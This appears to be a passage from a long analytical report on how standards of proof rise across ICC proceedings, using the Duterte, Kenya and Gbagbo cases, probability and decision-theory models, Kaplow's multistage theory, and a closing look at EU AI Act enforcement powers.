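In 2026, after a misconduct complaint against Karim Khan, the Prosecutor who had applied for the Gaza warrants, the question arose at the Court of whether proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard that protects people from prison, should also be required before someone loses a job. UN investigators compiled a file, and a panel of three judicial experts assessed it for the Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties, the body through which member states oversee the Court. *The ICC at an Inflection Point* (Karnavas, 2026), relying on press reports based largely on leaks, says the panel concluded that the evidence did not prove misconduct beyond reasonable doubt. The Bureau nevertheless moved the matter into disciplinary proceedings.

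Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor and special adviser to Khan, argued that the Court had to use the criminal standard because its staff can appeal to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization. That tribunal requires proof beyond reasonable doubt before an employer punishes misconduct. Karnavas answers that the Prosecutor is an elected official, not a member of staff. Under article 46 of the Statute, the member states vote on whether to remove him, and neither the Statute nor the Court's rules bind them to that tribunal's standard. The UN's appeals tribunal holds that disciplinary cases are not criminal and requires "clear and convincing evidence" when someone may lose a job.

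Karnavas also doubts that the panel could apply the criminal standard properly, because it appears to have worked from the investigators' file without hearing witnesses. He therefore rejects claims that the panel exonerated Khan or that the allegations are proven. Untested evidence that falls short of the criminal standard might still meet a lower one.

Karnavas has the stronger argument on the text of the Statute. But he does not propose a standard of his own and leaves the choice to the member states. Khan's supporters can fairly object if the states choose a lower standard only after learning that the evidence failed a higher one. A developer could make the same complaint if a regulator waited to see the evidence on a dangerous training run before deciding how much proof was needed to halt it.

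## Do the thresholds separate strong cases from weak ones?

If the Court's rising thresholds work, weak cases should fail early, before a suspect has spent years in custody, and strong ones should end in convictions. The case against Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, has passed the first three thresholds, and his trial opened on 30 November 2026. The case shows what evidence the judges had at each step.

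### From a campaign of killings to one man

In May 2021 the Prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, asked to investigate killings in the Philippine government's "war on drugs". She estimated that between 12,000 and 30,000 civilians had died in it from July 2016 to March 2019. According to the ICC's *Decision on the Prosecutor’s request for authorisation of an investigation* (2021), she supplied 391 items of supporting material, including police reports, UN documents, press articles and NGO reports. The judges also received 204 submissions from victims, nearly all collective, on behalf of 1,530 individuals and 1,050 families.

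Nobody disputed that the police had killed thousands of people, and the Philippine Drug Enforcement Agency had itself published a figure of 5,281 deaths. The dispute was about the circumstances, since the police repeatedly said that a suspect had drawn a gun first. The judges examined individual deaths to see whether this was plausible. The police said that seventeen-year-old Kian Delos Santos had opened fire on them. Witnesses and security camera footage indicated that officers had dragged him unarmed into an alley, and an autopsy found that he was face down on the ground when the first two bullets hit him. For other killings the judges had much less, such as an eyewitness account given to a journalist.

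Bensouda argued that the court should decide at a later stage whether a particular officer had acted in self-defence. The judges authorised the investigation on 15 September 2021. They wrote that unclear or conflicting accounts call for an investigation, "provided that the relevant requirements have been met". The first half of that sentence comes from the 2015 ruling on the Gaza flotilla, and the condition in the second half partly answers Cross's objection to it.

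The investigation soon stopped because the Philippines asked the Court in November 2021 to defer to the country's own inquiries, as states are allowed to do. The judges let the Prosecutor resume in January 2023, and the Appeals Chamber upheld that decision in July by three votes to two (Bradfield, in *Situation in the Republic of the Philippines*).

The application for Duterte's arrest followed on 10 February 2025, and the judges granted it 25 days later. In the ICC's *Warrant of Arrest for Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2025), they found reasonable grounds to believe that he was responsible for at least 43 murders. The Davao Death Squad, a group of police officers and hired gunmen that he allegedly founded and led as mayor of Davao City, had killed 19 of the victims, and the police, or people working under them, had killed the other 24 around the country. The judges connected Duterte to these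 deaths because he had allegedly armed the squad, told subordinates to kill suspected criminals, paid rewards, promised immunity, and moved trusted officers from Davao into national posts.

The judges refused the Prosecutor's request to include torture and rape as well. They accepted that the acts fitted the definitions of these crimes, but found too little to connect them to the wider attack on alleged criminals. They also left out one killing because its motive was unrelated to the anti-crime policy. So the judges did look at the allegations one by one, although a footnote describes the accepted incidents as "retained as proven", which is far too strong for a finding of reasonable grounds.

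Police arrested Duterte in Manila on 11 March 2025, and he has been in custody in The Hague since (Human Rights Watch, 2026). By the time of his confirmation hearing, the Prosecutor had expanded the list of incidents to 49, with 78 victims, two of whom had survived. There were now three charges, covering 19 victims in Davao, 14 so-called high-value targets and 45 people attacked during neighbourhood clearance operations. The Prosecutor relied on police records and 26 witnesses, 11 of them insiders, for evidence of the incidents themselves. The insiders matter because a human rights report can document a shooting but usually can't establish who ordered it.

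The defence had its first chance to offer innocent explanations. Duterte's lawyers pointed to speeches in which he told the police to shoot only in self-defence, and said that "neutralise", the word used for dealing with suspects, meant arresting them. The judges replied that the same speeches contained explicit instructions to kill unlawfully, and that there was enough evidence that "neutralise" meant "kill". On 23 April 2026 they unanimously confirmed all three charges, with some edits. The Prosecutor had written that the squad and its national successor "predominantly" carried out the attack, and the judges struck out "predominantly" because it left open who else might have been involved.

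Duterte pleaded not guilty when the trial opened (AFP's *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial* (2026)). The judges had ruled in September that he was fit to stand trial, after an expert panel unanimously found that he could understand the charges and instruct his lawyers (ICC's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026)). The charges now list 84 murders and two attempted murders, and prosecutors plan to call 70 to 100 witnesses (ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026)). A verdict is unlikely before 2028 (Daily Maverick's *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte goes on trial at ICC* (2026)).

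| Step | Date | Main evidence | Killings at issue | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation authorised | 15 September 2021 | 391 items, mostly official documents, press and NGO reports; victims' submissions | An estimated 12,000 to 30,000 | Under four months after the request |
| Arrest warrant | 7 March 2025 | The Prosecutor's own file, seen by the judges alone | 43 | Almost three and a half years |
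| Charges confirmed | 23 April 2026 | Insiders and other witnesses, police records, speeches; defence evidence | 76, and two attempts | Thirteen and a half months |
| Trial opens | 30 November 2026 | 70 to 100 witnesses planned | 84, and two attempts | Seven months |

The claim about Duterte became narrower as the standard rose, but the number of killings at issue did not steadily shrink. It fell from thousands to 43 and then doubled. In 2021 the judges only needed to think that someone had committed crimes against humanity. Now the Prosecutor has to prove that Duterte, who was often far from the scene, shared a plan to kill or was responsible in one of the other ways charged. His lawyers dispute this. Daily Maverick reports that they told the court there was no state-wide policy and that he cannot be held responsible for murders by police and armed groups.

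At every step the judges removed peripheral parts of the case and let the central accusation through. This pattern alone doesn't show whether the thresholds separate strong cases from weak ones, because it could result from effective screening of a strong case or lax screening of a weak one.

### How the other cases ended

By 2025 the Court's judges had publicly issued warrants for about sixty people and summonses for nine, and around thirty suspects were still at large. Few applications for warrants are known to have failed, though refusals can stay secret. Judges refused one for Bosco Ntaganda in 2006 because they thought he was not senior enough. The Appeals Chamber reversed that decision, and he is now serving a thirty-year sentence.

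The next threshold is more informative. By the end of 2025, Pre-Trial Chambers had ruled on charges against 25 people, not counting those accused only of offences such as bribing witnesses.

| What happened | People | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Judges refused every charge | 4 | Abu Garda, Mbarushimana, Kosgey, Ali |
| Conviction | 9 | Lubanga, Katanga, Al Mahdi, Ntaganda, Ongwen, Al Hassan, Yekatom, Ngaïssona, Abd-Al-Rahman |
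| Acquittal | 4 | Ngudjolo, Bemba (on appeal), Gbagbo, Blé Goudé |
| Case ended without a verdict | 4 | Muthaura, Kenyatta, Ruto, Sang |
| Death before trial | 1 | Jerbo |
| Still at large | 2 | Banda, Kony |
| Trial without a verdict yet | 1 | Said |

Some of the convictions were still open to appeal at that date, and Al Mahdi had pleaded guilty. Duterte's charges came after the count.

The judges stopped the cases against four of the 25 suspects at the confirmation stage and sent the other 21 to trial. Of those 21 cases, 17 had ended for reasons other than the defendant's death, eight of them in an acquittal or without a verdict. That looks like a poor record if confirmation is supposed to keep cases that cannot succeed from going to trial.

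But the record changed a lot over time. Of the first ten people whose charges the judges confirmed, between 2007 and 2012, only Lubanga and Katanga were convicted and had their convictions last. Of the next ten, between 2014 and 2021, seven were convicted, two were acquitted and one was still waiting for a verdict. All four cases in which the judges refused to confirm any charges also date from the early period, the last two from January 2012. The judges have since stopped fewer cases, and more of those they let through have ended in conviction. The legal standard stayed the same, so the more likely explanation is that the Prosecutor started to bring better cases, or at least cases that were easier to prove.

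None of the nine people who received a summons instead of a warrant has been convicted. Six of them were the Kenya suspects. Of the other three, Abu Garda had his charges rejected by the judges, one died, and Banda stopped cooperating and now faces a warrant.

### The six Kenya suspects

The Prosecutor named six men in December 2010, three from each side of the violence that followed the 2007 election. The judges summoned all of them in March 2011 and heard the two groups separately that September.

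On 23 January 2012 the judges sent four of the six to trial and refused the charges against the other two. For Henry Kosgey, a politician, the Prosecutor had relied on one anonymous witness without enough corroboration. For Mohammed Hussein Ali, the former head of the police, the judges found too little evidence that his force had taken part in the attacks. Both decisions seem to be the sort of early screening the Statute's drafters intended.

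The four cases that passed fared no better. In March 2013 Bensouda withdrew the charges against Francis Muthaura, who had run Kenya's civil service. She said that a crucial witness had taken back part of his story and admitted accepting bribes, that other witnesses had died or were too afraid to testify, and that the government had not handed over important evidence.

Uhuru Kenyatta, Muthaura's co-accused, won the presidency that same month. His trial never began. In December 2013 Bensouda said that one of her main witnesses no longer wanted to testify and another had admitted to lying about a key event. She asked for more time, partly to obtain Kenyatta's financial and telephone records from the government he now led. A year later the judges found that Kenya had not cooperated in good faith, but they refused to postpone the trial again, and Bensouda dropped the case.

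William Ruto, by then deputy president, and Joshua Sang, a radio presenter, did stand trial, starting in September 2013. Several witnesses changed their accounts or refused to continue. The trial judges wanted to use their earlier statements to investigators, but the Appeals Chamber ruled this out in February 2016 because the rule had been amended to allow it after the trial began, and applying the amendment would have harmed the accused. Two months later, the judges ended the trial without acquitting either man.

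This could mean that confirmation failed, because the judges approved charges that rested on a few witnesses whom they had never seen and who turned out to be unreliable. It could also mean that the evidence was adequate in January 2012 and people then destroyed it. The judges in the Ruto case believed there had been interference, and the Court issued warrants for three Kenyans accused of bribing or trying to bribe witnesses. One of them, the lawyer Paul Gicheru, surrendered and went on trial, but died in 2022 before a verdict.

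Both readings are probably partly true. The witness who took bribes in Muthaura's case may never have been reliable, and a case that relied more on documents and less on witnesses who could be intimidated would have been harder to destroy. Judges applying a threshold can assess only the evidence available on the day of the decision, and that evidence may no longer exist by the trial, particularly if the suspect is free and his allies control the police.

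### What the figures can't tell us

Measuring how well a screening step works requires knowing how many guilty people it lets go and how many innocent people it sends on. Medical researchers can compare a quick test with a more reliable one, but the Court has no independent record of who was guilty to compare its decisions with. Acquittals don't provide one, because an acquittal means only that the Prosecutor did not prove the case. The four people whose charges the judges refused to confirm never stood trial at the Court on those charges, so nobody knows how those trials would have ended.

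The conviction rate doesn't show whether the thresholds separate strong cases from weak ones. One Prosecutor could bring ten strong cases, have them all approved by judges who didn't read them, and win nine convictions. Another could bring the same ten cases and ten hopeless ones, have the hopeless ones stopped by the judges, and also win nine convictions. The rate would be 90 per cent in both courts, although only the second court's judges screened the cases.

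We should not expect every confirmed case to end in conviction, because the standard of proof is higher at trial. If no one were ever acquitted, that might suggest that pre-trial judges were already demanding the level of proof required for conviction. Judges made that mistake at an earlier stage, when they considered the warrant for al-Bashir's arrest.

The sample is also very small, with nine convictions in thirteen verdicts, or 69 per cent. Even if those thirteen were a random sample of the cases the Court might bring, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 42 to 87 per cent. The sample is not random, because it excludes everyone who avoided arrest, and suspects protected by a government are more likely to avoid arrest than defeated militia leaders. This difference may also explain part of the improvement after 2012. Most of the later defendants had been rebels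 or militia commanders, while four of the earlier ten were powerful Kenyans or their allies, whose side stayed in or near government.

Somewhat better evidence comes from cases where pre-trial judges identified a specific weakness and the trial later tested it. Laurent Gbagbo's case is the clearest example. Two judges adjourned it in June 2013, partly because the evidence of a policy of attacking civilians was weak. The trial judges who acquitted him in 2019 found, among other things, that the Prosecutor had not proved such a policy. The screening identified a real problem but did not stop the case.

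### Waiting until a case is nearly ready for trial

Luis Moreno Ocampo, the first Prosecutor, favoured short investigations with relatively few witnesses, and often kept building the case after the suspect had been named. Bensouda, who took over in June 2012, changed this. In her first strategic plan, published in 2013, she promised deeper investigations and said that cases should be as ready for trial as possible when her office applied for a warrant, and at the latest by the confirmation hearing. Karim Khan's later test, a realistic prospect of conviction, has a similar aim.

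In December 2019, after the Kenya cases had collapsed and Bemba and Gbagbo had been acquitted, the Court's member states commissioned an Independent Expert Review. Its nine members, led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone, made 384 recommendations in September 2020. They urged the Prosecutor to consider a higher bar for the gravity of the crimes she takes on and to generally limit preliminary examinations to about two years. The advice was mostly about choosing fewer matters and managing them better, and a Prosecutor can follow it without any change to the standards of proof.

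The table compares a case from before the change of policy with one from after it.

| | Gbagbo | Duterte |
|---|---|---|
| From authorised investigation to warrant | Seven weeks | Almost three and a half years |
| From first appearance to confirmed charges | Two and a half years | Thirteen months |
| From confirmed charges to the start of the trial | Nineteen months | Seven months |
| Time in the Court's custody when the trial started | Over four years | Over twenty months |

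If the Prosecutor gathers most of the evidence before an arrest, one would expect much of the waiting to take place while the suspect is still free. The Duterte and Gbagbo cases fit that pattern, but two cases don't prove that the policy worked, and some of the delay had other causes. More than a year of the delay before Duterte's warrant came from the dispute over the Philippines' own inquiries, and Gbagbo's illness and his lawyers' requests held up his hearing.

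Waiting until a case is ready for trial is fairer to the suspect, but it may harm others. Witnesses have to stay safe for longer, evidence can disappear, and a suspect who is still in power can go on committing crimes. If an AI regulator waited until its case was complete, the training run might already have finished. The policy also makes the Court's formal thresholds harder to evaluate. When a Prosecutor holds back every case that would fail at trial, the judges approve nearly everything, and it is difficult to know whether they would have stopped a weak case.

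### What weak screening cost Gbagbo

Gbagbo arrived in The Hague on 30 November 2011 and left the detention centre on 1 February 2019, seven years and two months later. His release was conditional, and his acquittal did not become final until March 2021. Blé Goudé, his co-accused, spent almost five years in custody.

Poor screening does not explain all of that time. Even a sound case needs a hearing, and some people who are properly charged will be acquitted. The period after June 2013 is harder to defend. The judges adjourned that month instead of refusing to confirm the charges, and Gbagbo stayed in detention for another five years and eight months. If they had refused, the warrant would have lapsed and he would have gone free unless another court wanted him. The Prosecutor could have charged him again once she had the evidence.

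In defence of the adjournment, the judges could not have known how the trial would end, and two of the three were satisfied by the evidence in 2014. The victims' families also had an interest in a trial. A refusal might have ended the case for good, since a former president with supporters across the region would have been hard to arrest again.

The Statute offers little to a person who has been through this. Compensation after an acquittal requires a "grave and manifest miscarriage of justice", which the judges have read narrowly. Ngudjolo and Blé Goudé applied for it after their acquittals and failed, as did Bemba, who had spent ten years in custody.

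The rising thresholds created part of the problem. Judges can keep a suspect in custody before trial for as long as the conditions for the warrant hold, and those conditions require only reasonable grounds. So in June 2013 the evidence against Gbagbo could be too weak for a trial but strong enough to keep him locked up while the Prosecutor looked for more. Under Article 60, judges must consider releasing someone whose detention has been unreasonably long because the Prosecutor delayed inexcusably, but the article sets no deadline. A fixed limit on how long a person can be held at the lower standard would have forced a decision sooner, whatever the judges thought of the evidence.

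## Can the thresholds be expressed as probabilities, and how high should each be?

Neither the Rome Statute nor the Court's rules put a percentage on any of the four thresholds. American law uses some similar phrases, and researchers there have asked judges and jurors to express them as probabilities. Another approach is to use decision theory to work out how high a threshold should be, based on the harm each kind of mistake would do.

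### What American judges answered

In 1981, McCauliff sent a questionnaire to the United States federal district and circuit judges and the justices of the Supreme Court, asking how much certainty, from 0 to 100 per cent, each of nine legal phrases required. *Burdens of Proof* (1982) reports the answers of 195 judges, some of whom skipped parts. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) put similar questions to 124 judges, all but three of them from state courts, at training conferences between 2007 and 2012.

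| Phrase | A typical use in American law | Average, 1981 | Average, 2007–2012 (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief police stop | 30% | 42% (22.5) |
| Reasonable cause | Arrest or search | 41% | Not asked |
| Probable cause | Arrest or search | 45% | 50% (16.6) |
| Substantial probability | Detention before trial | Not asked | 55% (17.6) |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil cases | 55% | 54% (5.4) |
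| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending a parent's rights | 75% | 73% (10.6) |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90% | 90% (7.0) |

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers were spread around the average.

The two surveys gave similar figures for reasonable doubt, and so did an older one. *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) reported an average of 8.9 out of 10 from about 400 judges. But 21 of the 171 judges who answered McCauliff's question about reasonable doubt wrote 100 per cent. Judge Jack Weinstein, who had polled the ten judges of his own court in New York, pointed out that a court with that standard would never convict anyone.

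Jurors may accept a lower probability. The 69 jurors in Simon and Mahan's study gave an average answer of 7.9 out of 10, and in a 1996 experiment by Horowitz and Kirkpatrick, 480 adults eligible for jury service put the prosecution's burden at 61 per cent.

Judges disagreed much more about the standards they apply before a trial. For probable cause, the answers McCauliff received ran from 10 to 90 per cent. Of the judges, 78 answered below 50 per cent, 52 exactly 50, and 36 above. They also put "reasonable cause" about four points lower on average, although the Supreme Court treats the two phrases as equivalent. The 2016 article concludes from similar disagreement that different judges will rule differently on the same facts. That is plausible, but judges may not base their rulings on the number they put on a form.

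Many judges dislike expressing standards of proof as probabilities. Some told McCauliff that proof is a matter of quality, or that judges do not think in percentages. In 2004 an appeals court in Washington, DC, overturned a robbery finding against a juvenile because the only witness had rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The majority cited Simon and Mahan, and the dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify proof "a search for fool's gold". The majority's comparison of the witness's rating with the standard of proof was loose, since a witness's confidence is not the probability that she is right.

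Still, stating a standard as a number sometimes affects verdicts when rewording it does not. According to *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, Kagehiro and Stanton found in 1985 that changing the legal wording of the standard made no difference to students' verdicts in mock trials. When they told the students to require a probability of 51, 71 or 91 per cent, the higher figures led to more acquittals.

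None of these averages applies directly to the Court. Neither questionnaire included "substantial grounds to believe". McCauliff's included "substantial evidence", which the judges put at 49 per cent, but American courts use that phrase to review decisions that someone else has already made. The judges surveyed were also all American, while the Court's judges come from several legal traditions. The respondents were answering in the abstract, so they may have written down what they took to be correct doctrine, as one critic said of Simon's judges.

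The Court's test for an arrest warrant is also hard to express as a probability. It requires guilt to be one reasonable conclusion from the evidence, and a conclusion can be reasonable whether its probability is 30 per cent or 60 per cent.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a decision-maker must choose once between acting on a claim and doing nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *F* the cost of acting when it is false, and *M* the cost of failing to act when it is true. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × *M*. Acting is the better choice when

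(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

| Costs | Threshold | Where such costs might apply |
|---|---|---|
| *F* is ten times *M* | 10/11, or about 0.91 | Conviction, if it is better that ten guilty people go free than that one innocent person is punished |
| *F* equals *M* | 0.50 | An ordinary civil claim |
| *M* is nine times *F* | 0.10 | A cheap precaution against a serious harm |

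The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the same rule in the form of odds, and notes that a fuller analysis would also count the benefits of correct decisions. We can include those benefits without changing the formula by defining *F* as how much worse acting is than not acting when the claim is false, and *M* as how much worse not acting is than acting when the claim is true.

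The threshold depends only on the ratio of *F* to *M*. This weakens the argument that the Court should require more evidence to arrest a head of state because the arrest would disrupt diplomacy. The disruption raises *F*, but *M* may rise by as large a factor, since a president who stays free can order more killings than a sergeant can.

A threshold of 0.91 also does not mean that ten guilty people will go free for each innocent person convicted. If a court using that threshold tried a hundred people who were each 95 per cent likely to be guilty, it would convict all of them. On average five would be innocent, and no guilty person would go free.

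The rule supports rising thresholds at the Court. An unnecessary investigation wastes money and staff time, a mistaken arrest can deprive someone of freedom for months, and a mistaken conviction can do so for decades. But the Prosecutor has to prove different things at each step, so the four thresholds do not fall on a single scale.

### Why an early step can need much less

The basic rule treats each decision as the last one. An investigation is different because its main purpose is to improve a later decision.

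In an invented example, a court receives 1,000 allegations, each against a different person, and 200 of them are true. Letting a guilty person go counts as a loss of 100 units and convicting an innocent one as a loss of 900, so the threshold for conviction is 0.90. Each investigation counts as a loss of 5 units. It finds convincing evidence against 80 per cent of the guilty and 1 per cent of the innocent. The court can drop every allegation, or investigate them all and convict where it finds such evidence.

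| | Drop all | Investigate all |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people who go free | 200, costing 20,000 | 40, costing 4,000 |
| Innocent people in prison | 0 | 8, costing 7,200 |
| Cost of investigating | 0 | 5,000 |
| Total cost | 20,000 | 16,200 |

Investigating is the better policy, even though each allegation is initially only 20 per cent likely to be true. Investigators find convincing evidence against 168 people, of whom 160 are guilty. Each of the 168 is therefore about 95 per cent likely to be guilty, which is high enough to convict.

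The basic formula gives the lowest probability at which an investigation is worthwhile, as long as *F* and *M* include the later consequences of investigating. Investigating a false allegation brings a loss of 5, plus a 1 per cent risk of losing 900 through a wrongful conviction, so *F* is 14. Investigating a true one has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a loss of 100, less the 5 lost on the investigation, so *M* is 75. The threshold is 14 / (14 + 75), or about 0.16. Counting only the 5 for a wasted investigation and the full 100 for a missed criminal would give a threshold of about 0.05, which would lead to too many investigations unless investigations always caught the guilty and never led to a wrongful conviction.

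The early threshold therefore depends on how harmful and how reliable the next step is. If each investigation did 50 units of harm instead of 5, perhaps because the suspect was in custody throughout, the starting probability would need to be about 0.66.

The sensible first threshold also depends on the final one. Suppose the law required a 99 per cent probability for conviction and everything else stayed the same. Convincing evidence would still bring the 1,000 allegations only to 95 per cent, so the court would spend 5,000 on investigations and convict nobody. An investigation could lead to a conviction only if the allegation was at least 55 per cent likely to be true beforehand, so raising the final threshold from 90 to 99 per cent would raise the sensible first threshold from 16 to 55 per cent. A Prosecutor who seeks a warrant only when there is a realistic prospect of conviction reasons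 in a similar way.

### Kaplow's theory of stages

Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, analyses such sequences in general, mainly with American civil cases in mind. He is an economist of law at Harvard, and his main concern is how the prospect of legal proceedings changes what people do beforehand. The prospect of a case going forward deters some harmful acts. It also discourages some innocent ones that look similar from the outside, which he calls chilling. At an early stage, he argues, a case should continue only if

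deterrence gain > chilling cost + continuation costs.

To find the deterrence gain, he asks how many people would change their minds. If continuing a certain kind of case raises the expected cost of a harmful act from 50 to 60, it deters only people who would gain between 50 and 60 from the act. Those who would gain less were already deterred, and those who would gain more will still act. Deterring an act prevents the harm and saves the expected legal costs, but the person loses the benefit, which averages about 55 here.

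A low threshold for arrest can also chill innocent acts. In the example of the governor who bused a minority out of a border town, it might deter a governor who wants to expel people, but it might also make an honest one hesitate to evacuate a town as the front line approaches.

No proceedings remain to be paid for at the final stage, so continuation costs drop out of the inequality. A trial can therefore require stronger evidence than a conviction. Suppose that either kind of mistake counts as a loss of 100, so that the final threshold is 0.50, and that a trial costs the equivalent of 60 and reaches the right answer nine times in ten. Holding the trial then brings an average loss of 70 (60 for the trial and 10 for mistakes), while dropping the case brings an average loss of 100 × *p*. The trial is worth holding only if *p* is above 0.70, although a probability above 0.50 is enough to convict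 after the trial.

Kaplow admits that this order may seem jarring. It is less likely to be right for the Court, because a wrongful conviction there is much worse than a wrongful acquittal. With the figures in the earlier example, the harm from the second step would have to exceed 71 before that step needed a higher probability than conviction.

The best threshold for each stage also depends on the others. The stricter the first stage, the stronger the cases that pass it tend to be, which favours a more lenient rule later. But a very strict last stage is not a reason for a lenient first one, because money is then wasted on cases that will fail anyway, as happened under the 99 per cent standard.

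He advises starting with evidence that reveals a lot for little money. Thresholds that rise from stage to stage are then more likely to be right, because later steps cost more and reveal less. Separating two steps can also save money if the first one often ends the case. By the end of 2025, the Court's confirmation judges had refused to confirm any charges against four of 25 suspects. Assuming those four would otherwise have gone to trial, the hearings saved money only if a hearing cost, on average, less than 16 per cent as much as a trial. The hearings also have purposes other than saving money.

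Even for the final decision, Kaplow rejects a minimum probability of guilt in favor of a minimum likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the evidence would be if the act was harmful than if it was innocent. This ratio matters for deterrence because it compares how a rule changes the risk for people planning harmful acts and for people planning innocent ones. At earlier stages, a ratio is not enough either, because cases also differ in how much they will cost to continue. *Optimal Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow 2017) confirms formally that the best early rules are "qualitatively different" from the rule for liability.

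His analysis cannot give the Court numbers, because nobody knows how many commanders a warrant deters, and he warns that judges would struggle to find the information his rules require. He also distinguishes trials from the regulation of future conduct, such as approving a merger, where the value of a decision depends mostly on what happens next. A halt to AI training would be regulation of this kind, so the simpler two-stage example fits it better than the full theory of deterrence.

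### Is proof a probability at all?

Some legal scholars would object to all these calculations because they deny that proof is a matter of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a hypothetical case from 1979 that illustrates their objection. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill a guard, and there is no evidence of which prisoner took no part. Each prisoner is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, well above the judges' average for reasonable doubt, yet it seems wrong to convict any of them on that probability alone.

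Some critics of the probability view say a verdict requires knowledge, which no statistic can give. Others say the evidence must rule out every relevant way the verdict could be mistaken, which is close to the Court's rule that guilt must be the only reasonable conclusion.

Defenders reply that people trust eyewitnesses too much and statistics too little. Some American courts have upheld convictions based almost entirely on a DNA match from a database search, and the strength of that evidence is also largely statistical. Other defenders accept the intuition about the prisoners but add a condition, for example that the probability must be stable enough that one new witness would not sharply lower it.

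The critics are probably right that a high probability of guilt is not enough to convict someone, but it still seems necessary. A court that thought a defendant only 60 per cent likely to be guilty should not convict him, however good the story was. So the cost rule can set a minimum probability for conviction, even if judges must require something more.

The objection is much weaker at the first threshold. The 99 per cent figure would be an excellent reason to open an investigation into the guard's death, because nobody has to be singled out at that stage.

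### Many elements, one low probability

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen pointed out a problem with multiplying probabilities. If a civil claim has two independent parts and each is 70 per cent likely, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. The claimant has proved each part to the civil standard but not the whole claim. The problem is worse for the crimes the Court tries. If the Prosecutor had to prove five independent elements and each was 95 per cent likely, the probability of guilt would be only 77 per cent.

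One reply is to compare the claim with each rival account separately. In Cohen's case, there is a 49 per cent chance that both parts of the claim are true, a 21 per cent chance that only the first is, a 21 per cent chance that only the second is, and a 9 per cent chance that neither is. The full claim is therefore more probable than any single rival. But the rivals have a combined probability of 51 per cent, and a criminal defendant is entitled to an acquittal if any of them is true.

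A better reply is to judge the accusation as a whole. The elements of a crime are rarely independent. Minutes of a meeting that prove a policy of attacking civilians may also prove that the accused knew about it, so the probability of both can be close to the probability of each alone. Where the elements are independent, each of the five would need a probability of about 99 per cent for the whole accusation to reach 95 per cent. This makes complicated charges harder to prove, as it should, because they can be wrong in more ways.

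The multiplication also helps explain the dispute over the 45 incidents in the Gbagbo case. If each incident were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, all 45 would almost certainly not have happened, but it would be virtually certain that more than half had. The Appeals Chamber held that the Prosecutor needed to show only a "sufficient number" of incidents, which avoids an impossible demand. The pre-trial judges worried that several reports might share one anonymous source, in which case those reports would not be independent.

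### Thin evidence and thick evidence

Cohen also objected that a single number does not show how much evidence it is based on. After hearing one rumour, a prosecutor might think it 30 per cent likely that a general ordered an attack. She might give the same figure after two years of work and two hundred interviews that produced conflicting evidence, even though she would have learned far more.

Some who defend using probabilities would lower the figure when the case lacks evidence that a careful investigator should have found. That may be fair when the Prosecutor is to blame for the gap, but it is less convincing when the evidence was destroyed in the burning of a village, or when no investigation has started yet.

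Staged decisions offer a better answer, because the amount of evidence already gathered affects how much another step could change the probability. If the general's 30 per cent rests on a rumour, a few months of investigation might move it to 5 or to 90. If it rests on two hundred interviews, another ten would probably not change it. Investigating further makes sense in the first case and may not in the second, even though the probability is the same.

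This partly supports the judges who told the Prosecutor, in the dispute over the Gaza flotilla, that unclear facts are a reason to investigate, because an investigation can find out more when less is known. But a minimum probability is still needed. In the two-stage example, even an investigation that always found the truth would not be worth carrying out if the allegation was less than 5 per cent likely to be true.

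## Which AI rules already tie stronger responses to stronger findings?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, gives the European Commission a sequence of powers that looks a little like the Court's. The Commission can ask a developer for information, test its model, request that it reduce a risk, and request that it take the model off the market. AI companies' own policies call for stricter safeguards as models become more capable. Researchers have also proposed agreements that would stop the largest training runs. Most of these arrangements describe the danger in some detail but leave open how convincing the evidence of it must be.

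### From an alert to an evaluation

The Commission's powers cover general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must assess and reduce the large-scale risks these models pose. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. In its guidance, the Commission calls technical talks with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

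A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt the office to act. According to *Article 90*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The alert must give facts and reasons.

"Reason to suspect" sounds like the Court's lowest threshold, but the panel can warn of harm that has not happened yet, whereas the Prosecutor looks for a crime that has occurred or is occurring. Also, nobody is obliged to act on an alert. Under recital 163, in the Act's preamble, alerts are expected to "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers, after informing a board of member-state representatives. A state that refers a situation to the Court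 has more influence than the panel, because the Prosecutor must then investigate if the legal conditions are met.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request information without an alert or any suspicion, as long as the information is "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". It can therefore send the same request to a developer with a clean record as to one whose model has just broken into a hospital network. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

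Testing a model is more intrusive. Under Article 92, the Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to examine it. The AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is "insufficient" to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert. The words "in particular" make an alert one example among others, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* mentions only the alert when it describes this second ground.

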